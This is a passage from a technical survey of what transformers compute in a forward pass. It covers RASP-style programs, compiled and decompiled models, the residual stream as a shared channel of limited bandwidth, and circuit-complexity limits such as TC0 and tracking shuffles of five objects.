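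The trained models rarely used the written program. Across eight tasks, including two versions of a plain histogram, their attention patterns clearly matched it only for the histogram with a marker. Reversal matched in part. The second layer looked just like the flip matrix, but the head in the first layer favored the last position instead of averaging over the whole word. Attending to the last position would also reveal the length, since the last index is always one less. When the researchers added a training penalty for deviating from the written patterns on three of the harder tasks, the models learned similar patterns and reached over 99% accuracy, so a transformer can run these programs even though ordinary training often doesn't find them.

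### Compiling programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the size of the transformer but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that produces the weights without any training. It works in six steps:

1. Trace which operations use which results.
2. List the values each result can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
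3. Translate each operation separately into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. Assign each block to a layer after everything it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one indicates whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. The feed-forward step of layer 1 computes the "x" indicator, and the attention step of layer 2 averages it over the positions so far to get the answer. The other two steps do nothing.

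Tracr restricts RASP somewhat. Programs can't combine selection matrices with "and" or "or", the input must start with a marker, and the compiled model leaves out the usual rescaling of vectors. Lindner and colleagues still compiled solutions to all the tasks in the original RASP paper. Compiled models are mainly useful for testing interpretability tools, because the researcher knows the right explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two collections for this purpose, one with 121 programs written by GPT-4 and one with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

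Other researchers have set a transformer's weights by hand so that it works as a general-purpose computer, with the same weights for every program. Giannou and colleagues (2023) needed 10 layers for a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is not positive. That instruction is enough for any computation, though programs become very long. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into 8 layers by turning all of them into subtraction. For example, it adds a number by subtracting its negative and copies a number by subtracting zero from it. Early layers fetch the instruction and prepare the two numbers, layer 4 subtracts, and the remaining layers store the result, choose the next instruction and correct rounding errors.

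Each pass through the 8 layers executes one instruction. The default version has 4.7 million parameters, 99.9% of them zero, and can hold programs of up to 928 instructions. Turkcan used a compiler for a subset of C to run a 284-instruction Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake. The machine passed all 111 correctness tests.

Loom, however, doesn't follow a language model's access rules. It has no causal mask, and its entire state after each pass becomes the input to the next, while a language model gets back only the token it has just picked. Turkcan contrasts Loom with an interpreter that Christos Tzamos published in March 2026, which runs programs in WebAssembly, a low-level code format for browsers. The interpreter has 7 layers and writes out each execution step as tokens, so it works within those rules.

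### What training finds

Hand-built weights show only that a solution exists. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead learned the program through training. They restricted a transformer so that each part reads named variables and writes its result to a separate place, and each ordinary attention head attends to exactly one position. After training, they could convert the model into a Python program that behaves identically.

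On inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the learned programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, but reached only 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. They were much larger than the handwritten programs. The best models for reversing and sorting used three layers with eight heads each, where RASP needs two layers with one head. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied on rules of thumb, such as a head that attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling most later ones. For many tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program within the same restrictions, but training failed to find it.

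Part of this may be specific to their method, because training over discrete choices is hard and standard transformers did better on most of the tasks. Still, a theory of what transformers learn needs a narrower language than RASP, which allows any element-wise function, however complicated.

### RASP-L and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposed such a language, RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". It has a causal mask, and the last entry of the output is the next token. All values are small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them. For instance, it can't halve an index, because position vectors that support halving at length 20 probably won't support it at length 50.

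Their test is length generalization, meaning whether a model trained on short inputs also handles longer ones. They suggest that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Their conjecture is that a model is likely to generalize if:

- a single transformer can solve the task at every length
- the solution is a short RASP-L program
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them

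| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from a to b | yes | trained up to length 60: nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token | yes | trained up to length 10: median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copy a text without repeated tokens | yes | trained up to length 40: perfect at 50 |
| Sort | yes | trained up to length 35: strong at 50 |
| Copy a text made of two tokens | no | fails |
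| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Even or odd number of ones | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The two copying tasks require different methods, though they look almost the same to a person. If no token repeats, the model can find the current token in the original text and write the token that followed it. An attention head that does this, with help from an earlier layer, is called an induction head. If the text consists only of a's and b's, the current token occurs in many places, so the model has to track exact positions, which RASP-L doesn't allow.

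The best evidence for the conjecture comes from changing a task so that a short program exists. When two numbers are added, the carry moves from right to left, but a model normally writes the answer from left to right. Zhou and colleagues reversed the digits of the answer and labeled the digits with letters, so that the model could match them without arithmetic on positions. Most models trained on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit problems with the longest possible carries. None generalized with the labels and the usual digit order until the researchers trained on a more varied mix of carry lengths. For the even-or-odd task, they had the model write down the running answer after each 1, and every model trained up to length 40 was perfect at length 50. But intermediate steps lowered accuracy at finding the most frequent token, where they needed a longer program than the task itself.

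They also compared program length with a general measure of simplicity, the degree of a polynomial. They trained a model to say whether 20 bits were all ones, using examples in which the last five bits were always ones. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits these examples ignores the last five bits. But checking for a zero anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, and the trained model checked all 20 bits with 100% accuracy.

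The conjecture's weak point is the word "short", because Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they couldn't write a simple program for it, and finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. The conjecture doesn't cover how far a model will generalize, and they leave open whether the trained weights resemble the program.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, report what looks like a counterexample. They trained small encoder-decoder models to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. All three have very short RASP programs, yet every model failed as soon as the input was longer than in training. In copying and swapping, what the models wrote was mostly correct, but they stopped too early. This counts against RASP as a guide to learning more than against RASP-L. RASP produces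 the whole copy at once, in place, but these models had to write it token by token, which is the copying task that RASP-L rules out. Each model also saw only a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40, so stopping by 40 always worked in training. (The reversal models had one layer, where the RASP program needs two.)

### Counting programs and proofs

Later work replaced "short program" with membership in a precisely defined language. In 2024, Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP (Counting RASP), whose programs compute only counts and true-or-false values. For example, a program can check brackets nested up to four deep by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones at each position. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0.

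*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) summarizes the main theorem, which Xinting Huang and others proved in 2025. It states that if a C-RASP program with some added operations on positions solves a task, transformers with absolute position vectors generalize to longer inputs. The proof depends on a formal model of training. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantees for C-RASP and its successor C*-RASP assume an idealized learner and concern a series of transformers, trained on increasingly long inputs or large vocabularies, that converge on one algorithm. They don't guarantee that a particular model trained on inputs up to length 50 will generalize to longer ones.

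The 2025 work also proved that two simple tasks, even-or-odd and the flip-flop, can't be expressed in the language. In the flip-flop, "a" turns a switch off, "b" turns it on, "e" leaves it alone, and the model must output whether the switch is on. The answer depends only on the last letter that isn't an "e", but the total numbers of a's and b's don't determine which came last. Checking plans poses the same difficulty, because whether a fact holds can depend on the last action that changed it.

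*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which tasks solvable by finite automata have C-RASP programs. Roughly, these are the tasks that a chain of counters can solve, where each counter stays within fixed limits and can use the results of the counters before it. An efficient procedure can decide whether a given task qualifies.

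They tested this on 125 such tasks. They trained small models without position vectors to give the automaton's state after each symbol in strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of up to 500 symbols, the models stayed nearly perfect on tasks with a C-RASP program and deteriorated rapidly on the others. But Yang and colleagues selected heavily for success. For each task, they chose the model size that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five models were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best of those five. The successes therefore show that training can reach a general solution, but not that it usually does. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection.

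### Reading programs out of trained models

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) look for the program inside a trained transformer, which none of the experiments above did. They first rewrite the transformer as an equivalent program in a version of RASP with softmax attention, treating the rescaling of vectors as a fixed linear operation. This program is enormous because it has a variable for every path through the network. They then remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace the remaining matrices with simple rules where they can.

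A four-layer model trained to find the most frequent letter was converted into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. This program averages the tokens and picks the one with the largest share. A model that copied texts without repeated tokens contained the induction head that Zhou and colleagues had predicted. A sorting model worked by finding the smallest number larger than the current one, a simple method that differs from the counting program Weiss and colleagues wrote.

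Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if its predictions matched the model's on at least 90% of inputs. Models generalized to longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method produced a successful program for all eight. Models generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those. It failed on all six tasks where the models didn't generalize.

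This is the most direct evidence that trained transformers run short programs of this kind, but the method found no program for five models that generalized. Those models may work in some other way, or the method may have missed their programs. The second explanation seems likely in at least one case, because the method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for 3, where the simplified rescaling changed the model's behavior. All the models were small, and each was trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks, since researchers have already found induction heads in large models.

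## The forward pass as components sharing one channel of limited width

Tracr's compiled models give every variable its own part of the residual stream. Ordinary training doesn't assign separate parts, so all the heads and feed-forward steps of a trained model have to share one vector per position. Elhage and colleagues think of this vector as a communication channel. Each head adds its result to the channel, where any later component at the same position may read it, instead of passing it directly to another head. This description is about how much of a result gets through, unlike the ordered-memory description, which is mainly about when the result becomes available.

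### Reading and writing by projection

A component reads the channel by multiplying the vector by a matrix, which keeps some directions and drops the others. It writes by multiplying its result by a second matrix and adding the product to the vector. For an attention head, leaving out the rescaling, the whole operation is

output at position i = W_O · W_V · [α(i, 0) · h(0) + … + α(i, i) · h(i)]

where h(j) is the vector at position j before the layer. The weights α determine which positions the information comes from. W_V determines what the head takes from their vectors, and W_O determines where in the vector at position i the result goes.

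In GPT-3, an attention head's W_V matrix maps a vector of 12,288 numbers to 128, and its W_O matrix maps those 128 back to 12,288. The product of the two matrices therefore has a rank of at most 128, so the head can carry information along at most 128 independent directions, about 1% of the total.

Take a model whose vectors have only four entries. Entries 1 and 2 form subspace A, which describes the current word, and entries 3 and 4 form subspace B, which describes the topic of the sentence. Before layer 2, the vectors are:

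- "Fido" at position 0: (2, 1, 0, 5)
- "a" at position 2: (1, 0, 0, 0)

A head in layer 2 puts all its attention weight on "Fido", reads subspace A there and writes to subspace B at position 2. It adds (0, 0, 2, 1), so the vector for "a" becomes (1, 0, 2, 1). The head doesn't copy the 5 from position 0 because it doesn't read that entry. A later component that reads subspace B at position 2 now gets (2, 1), which came from "Fido", while one that reads subspace A there still gets (1, 0).

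Elhage and colleagues express such connections as "virtual weights", the product of the later component's reading matrix and the earlier component's writing matrix. In the example, this product passes Fido's two numbers unchanged to the reader of subspace B and is zero for the reader of subspace A. The number of layers between the two components doesn't matter, because those layers only add to the vector. Real subspaces don't have to line up with particular entries of the vector, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

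Components interfere when they write to the same subspace. If layer 3 adds (0, 0, 1, 1), a component that reads subspace B gets (3, 2) and can't separate out the part that came from Fido. Another component could first clear the subspace by reading (2, 1) and writing (−2, −1). Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models, where some neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read.

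Space in the channel should be scarce, because each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the channel has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the channel, and another 100 have yet to read from it.

### Channels between particular heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in GPT-2 small, which has vectors of 768 numbers and heads that carry 64. They started from a measure that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

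score = ‖W_read · W_write‖ / (‖W_read‖ · ‖W_write‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the four-entry example, the score is 0.71 for the reader of subspace B and 0 for the reader of subspace A. But in GPT-2, heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

The signal became clear when Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. One piece of a head in layer 8 matched a particular head in layer 9 far better than the other 63 did, scoring five standard deviations above the average.

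These heads help complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". An early head detects that "John" occurs twice. Heads in the middle layers then reduce the attention that a later head pays to "John", so the later head copies "Mary". The connection from the early head to the middle heads used two dimensions of the channel, and the connection from the middle heads to the later head used one. The one-dimensional signal reduces the later head's attention to either the first name or the second, without containing the name itself, and the researchers could switch between the two by changing the signal's size. Transplanting the signal from one sentence to another removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name on average, but reversed the answer in only 35% of cases.

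The same channel distinguishes objects less clearly as a list gets longer. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of 3 to 20 objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, and asked for the missing object. Three of these signals together form a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it make the last head attend to different objects. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the signals to the right region by hand raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy after this change was about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

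This is good evidence of a bottleneck in one mechanism, since changing three numbers changes the result so much. But the experimenters used the correct answer to choose the region, so the original failure may partly be a failure to find the right region. They also found no comparable channel for keys, the connection that induction heads rely on.

### Old content fades

Erasing something from the channel is harder than the example suggests, because the model rescales the vector before each step. A component that has to cancel (2, 1) might receive (0.8, 0.4), which isn't enough to determine the original size. It is simpler to write new content at a larger size, so that the old content makes up a smaller share of the vector.

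Measurements of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, fit this explanation. The vector's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. By layer 41, content that layer 5 wrote and no later layer reinforced has about a fifth of its original share of the vector. The growth appears to come largely from the weights, since the attention heads' matrices grow at about the same rate. However, the vectors in some other models get shorter in places, so those models may have learned to predict the scale well enough to erase earlier content.

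If old content fades, late layers should depend mostly on recent ones. An experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by letting each layer read only the outputs of the previous k layers. The smallest k at which the model performs about as well as the intact model is its effective layer horizon. At the smallest values of k, the average loss was almost 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell most steeply as k rose from 10 to 25, which suggests that layers use content from well over ten layers back but use less of it the older it is.

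The experiment can't give a precise horizon. The restriction has no effect on the first k layers, so with k = 25 more than half of the model runs normally. The truncated vectors are also unlike those the model processed in training, which may raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

### A small part that many components read

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for content that many different components can use. They worked mainly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at layer l changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

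J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l) over all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that points strongly in the "France" direction tends to make the model more likely to write "France", immediately or later.

The researchers then took prompts about France's capital, language and continent, replaced the "France" component of the vector with an equally large "China" component, and left the rest of the vector alone. The same swap changed all three answers to the ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they were twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in these directions. Similar swaps also changed the unstated middle step of two-step questions.

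About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were detectable at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Yet these directions have a large effect. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and tried to replace the item by swapping part of its representation. Swapping the part inside these directions, 6 to 7% of the variance, put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did this in only 5% of trials.

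Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these directions. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish despite the replacement. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but severely damaged translation and multi-step reasoning.

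In the middle layers, feed-forward steps also amplify the directions for this content up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads carries them between positions. Switching off the top 1% of heads for this task reduced how often the model could report an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off random heads didn't reduce it. Switching off the top heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

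The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may contain no such content, or the method may be unable to detect it. A test that doesn't use the lens favors the first explanation. The researchers blended the starting vectors of two countries. In the early layers, the model's vectors changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other.

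*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds the evidence for a working memory within the forward pass compelling and calls the lens useful but limited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for one of a set of invited commentaries, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote another.

### Does adding make the channel linear?

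Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The vector at a given layer is the sum of everything that earlier steps added to it, but this gives no way to predict the effect of a change. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v at layer 10. If the model were linear in the relevant sense, the vector at layer 30 would change by v, or by some simple function of v. But layers 11 to 30 all receive different inputs and compute different outputs, which depend nonlinearly on v.

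Hewitt adds that the sum is a trivial property, because even in a network that overwrites its vector at every layer, the current vector is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest and 0 for the rest. He also rejects the idea that components "read linearly". A feed-forward step begins with a matrix multiplication, but a nonlinear function immediately follows. If the first matrix has full rank, it doesn't ignore any direction.

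The objection is right about feed-forward steps, and it means virtual weights describe only the direct connection between two components, not the indirect effects through the layers in between. The objection applies less to attention heads. Once the attention weights and the rescaling are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and the head's low rank limits what it can carry. Defenders of linear methods also argue more broadly that, because every component uses matrices to read and write, directions are a sensible place to look for information even if the computation in between is nonlinear.

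Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often changes a model's behavior in useful ways, and suggests that residual connections may make solutions that allow this easier to learn. But he argues that experiments have to show the effect case by case, as the swaps at Anthropic and the interventions in GPT-2 do. His objection applies more strongly to the logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, as if all layers used the same directions. The Jacobian lens measures how the directions change between layers, though only as an average over many texts.

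### How much one read can carry

Even if all the space in the vector were available, attention would still have to bring in the right information from other positions. One limit is over-squashing, a term from graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph. Each node receives information from a growing number of other nodes, all of which has to fit into a vector of fixed size. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) treats a transformer as one of these networks, with positions as the nodes.

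The bound that Barbero and colleagues derived from the routes through the network applies to this effect. Written out, it limits how strongly the final vector at position n responds to the starting vector at position i:

‖∂h(n, L) / ∂h(i, 0)‖ ≤ C · (sum over all routes from i to n of the product of the weights along the route)

A step from position j to position k in one layer has weight α(k, j)/β, plus 1 if j = k. The 1 represents the residual stream, and the constant β replaces the rescaling. The last token has only one route, and each step on it has a weight of at least 1, so the token's bound never falls below C and doesn't force the model to lose information about it.

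Counting is a clearer case because an attention head returns averages, not totals. Its output is the same for ten identical values as for a thousand, unless position information or the causal mask helps distinguish them. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up strings of ones. When a string had around 100 ones or more, the model often answered exactly 100, which looks more like an estimate than a count.

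Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, derive a hard limit for a single layer. Their task is to combine two lookup tables. The text lists n people with their mothers, then n people with their professions, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. A layer with H heads, vectors of d numbers per head and p bits per number can't do this reliably if

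H · (d + 1) · p < n · log₂ n

The proof replaces the layer with three people who may exchange only limited messages. Faye knows the table of professions, Grace knows the table of mothers, and Xavier has the question and must give the answer.

1. Grace may send Xavier anything, so he learns who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know this, so she can't pick out the right profession for him.
2. If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible tables, and Faye needs n · log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which one she has.
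3. If she sends fewer, at least two different tables lead to the same message. For a person whose profession differs between them, Xavier can't know the answer.
4. Each head's result is a fraction. The part of it that comes from Faye's tokens consists of d numbers above the line and one below, so her whole message has only H · (d + 1) · p bits.

With GPT-3's dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the message is about 198,000 bits, which is too small once n exceeds roughly 14,000. Two tables of that size wouldn't fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The theorem also assumes random tables, and the error rate it guarantees never exceeds one third. The paper's tests are six short puzzles, such as working out a compass direction from three facts. GPT-3.5 and Bard, in versions from before late January 2024, got all six wrong, and GPT-4 got five wrong. The theorem can't explain failures on puzzles this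 short, because its limit applies only when n is in the thousands.

A second layer avoids the problem, because the first layer can bring the mother's name to the position of the question and the second can use it to look up her profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to longer chains. For a particular task with L lookups, a small model with L + 1 layers is enough, but a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the text's length. The text lists the lookup tables in the reverse of the order the model needs, so the causal mask prevents early positions from computing the right results in advance.

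This is an exact theorem about how the requirements grow, but it doesn't apply to models and texts of realistic size. For two layers, it requires H · d · p to be at most the 256th root of the text's length. A model as wide as GPT-3 would meet that condition only with a text of more than 10¹³⁰⁰ tokens.

### The bounded-attention model

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conjecture that trained language models can accurately pass only a small amount of information between positions, even if their architecture, including the size of their vectors, would allow more. The paper's term for this amount is the effective bandwidth.

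Their bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, cuts a text into two parts at any point. To compute the answer, the second part gets:

- all of its own tokens
- a summary of the first part in a bits, made without knowledge of the second part
- up to b tokens of the first part, chosen by a rule that looks at the whole second part but at only one earlier token at a time

The method has to work wherever the cut falls. A problem is "easy" if fixed values of a and b are enough for texts of any length, and "hard" if they have to grow with the length of the text.

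| Problem | What has to cross the cut | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Find the token at a given place | 1 token | easy |
| Check whether two bit strings are identical | 1 bit and 1 token | easy |
| Run a finite automaton with q states | log₂ q bits | easy |
| Decide whether a string has more ones than zeros | about log₂ n bits | hard |
| Decide whether a path connects two points in a graph | an amount that grows with the number of connections | hard |

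Checking whether two strings are identical is easy because the rule can pick out a single mismatch, which settles the question. But whether ones outnumber zeros depends on every token, which makes it hard to decide. Whether the first part of the input contains 50 or 51 ones changes the answer for some second part, so the summary of the first part must distinguish every possible count. Sending a few individual tokens along with the summary barely helps.

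Some assumptions favor the model by giving both parts unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of positions. Others restrict it, since the rule can select only original tokens, while a real transformer can also read the processed results in deeper memory blocks.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 100 random examples of each problem at each length, without intermediate reasoning. Most models did well on easy problems at every length. Accuracy dropped on the hard ones, and at length 200 even the large models were no better than guessing. The same pattern appeared in practical versions, where the models could find the one negative hotel review in a collection much more reliably than they could tell whether most reviews were positive. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, in some cases after more than 10,000 tokens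 of reasoning.

The failures occur on inputs too short for the width of the vector to be the cause. The count of ones in 200 bits fits in 8 bits, and a vector with thousands of entries has ample room for that. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what limits the bandwidth, and suggest that a low limit may even help models generalize.

Their classification also conflicts with the one from C-RASP. Telling whether the number of ones is even or odd takes a two-state automaton and so only one bit, so it is easy for a BAPO. But it has no C-RASP program, and the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained on it failed on longer inputs. Deciding whether ones outnumber zeros is simple in C-RASP, which can compare two counts, but hard for a BAPO. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) allows more communication. In its idealized transformers, the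 first half of a text needs to pass on at most C · log N bits, which is enough for a count, where N is the length of that half and C doesn't depend on N.

Extra layers don't help a BAPO, because both parts can already compute any function of the data they have, but the second part lacks data from the first. The majority and path problems stay hard even with several successive attention steps. Under the shared-channel view, some failures should therefore persist in deeper models, whereas a failure caused by too few steps should disappear when the model has enough layers.

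In a real transformer, however, each layer adds another read, so the total capacity between two parts of a text grows with depth. The prediction therefore depends on the conjecture that effective bandwidth stays small as models grow. In the tests, larger models did better overall but still got worse as length increased. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because the models differed in much more than their number of layers.

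A more direct test would control the amount of communication. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, presented at ICML in 2026, does this for image models by penalizing the information that attention writes to the residual stream during training. Depending on the size of the penalty, the resulting model ranges from one that processes each image patch separately to one with unrestricted attention.

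## The forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth, and what a written token adds

When too little information gets through attention, extra layers may not help much. On other tasks, the model could run out of layers because the task is a long chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before. Complexity theorists have studied this kind of limit in circuits for decades, and many of their results carry over to transformers.

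### Circuits and their depth

A circuit consists of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. Wires run from the input to the gates and from gates to later gates, without loops. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so with enough hardware the running time depends only on the depth.

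A single circuit takes inputs of one fixed length. An algorithm for all lengths therefore corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length n, and what matters is how the depth grows with n. In each of these three classes, the number of gates may grow only as a power of n:

| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates | constant |
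| NC¹ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | grows in proportion to log n |

A problem that is easy for TC⁰ circuits can be hard under the other descriptions. TC⁰ circuits contain majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A single majority gate can compute whether a string has more ones than zeros. No AC⁰ family can do this, and it is also hard in the bounded-attention model. TC⁰ circuits can also compute whether the number of ones is even or odd, a task on which trained transformers fail when the input gets longer.

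NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists expect it to contain more, but nobody has proved this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists an even weaker claim as open, that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. Most of the limits below therefore assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, or something similar.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

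Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a TC⁰ circuit family can do everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in one forward pass. Most of a layer's work is arithmetic on short numbers at one position, which takes constant depth. Only the weighted average in attention involves more numbers as the text grows, and majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth too. Each layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels in the circuit, and because the number of layers is also fixed, a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

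The proof assumes that every number in the network has a precision of about log n bits. That is enough to number the positions and to give each of n positions a weight of 1/n. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of length, while numbering the 2,048 positions in GPT-3's window takes only 11. The assumption does affect the result:

- With a constant number of bits, the model falls into the smaller class AC⁰, because it can't spread its attention evenly over an ever longer text.
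- With unlimited precision, earlier proofs made transformers as powerful as any computer.
- *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to levels of precision far beyond what is practical.

If TC⁰ doesn't contain every polynomial-time problem, such a transformer can't always solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a given grammar generates a given string. But these results concern what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't rule out that a particular model solves every system of equations that fits in its window.

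Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. The access rules involve the same tradeoff, since they keep the chain of steps short so that training can run in parallel.

### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a task with many dependent steps is to follow a row of objects through a series of shuffles. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each shuffle of five objects as five digits, which give the new places of the first to the fifth object. The shuffle 42315 moves the first object to place 4 and the fourth to place 1, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Here is a series of four:

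| Position | Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42315 | DBCAE |
| 1 | 12534 | DBAEC |
| 2 | 21345 | BDAEC |
| 3 | 23451 | CBDAE |

Suppose one layer can combine two shuffles, or apply one shuffle to a known order. The obvious method is to keep a running state. Position 0 already has its result, DBCAE, because its own shuffle determines it. In layer 1, position 1 reads that result and computes DBAEC. By the dependency rule, position 2 can't read DBAEC until layer 2, where it computes BDAEC, and position 3 can't read that until layer 3. Each later position adds one layer, so N shuffles take N − 1 layers. Position 3 does nothing in layers 1 and 2, even though it could already read all four shuffles.

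A tree of compositions uses the idle positions. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and it doesn't matter which neighbors the model combines first. So position 3 can start by combining the last two shuffles into one, 32451, without knowing where any object is. Meanwhile, position 1 combines the first two into 32514. In layer 2, position 3 reads that result and combines it with its own:

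| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 42315 | 12534 | 21345 | 23451 |
| After layer 1 | 42315 | 32514 | 21534 | 32451 |
| After layer 2 | 42315 | 32514 | 31524 | 42135 |

The last entry, 42135, turns ABCDE into CBDAE, the same result as applying the four shuffles one by one. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles a vector can cover, so N shuffles take log₂ N layers, rounded up. For example, 100 shuffles take 7 layers instead of 99.

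The difficulty of tracking a series of shuffles depends on the number of objects. With three objects, a running even-or-odd value and a count modulo 3 are enough to work out the final order, and a TC⁰ circuit can compute both in constant depth. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that constant depth is enough for every finite automaton that can be built from such counters and from memory cells that an input can reset. These include automata that track shuffles of four objects, but not of five. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a series of shuffles of five objects. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through a series of shuffles of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal.

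### How many layers are enough

The tree needs more layers as the series gets longer, but not many. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a transformer that simulates any given finite automaton on n tokens, using

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 32 layers therefore has enough for 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers has enough for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

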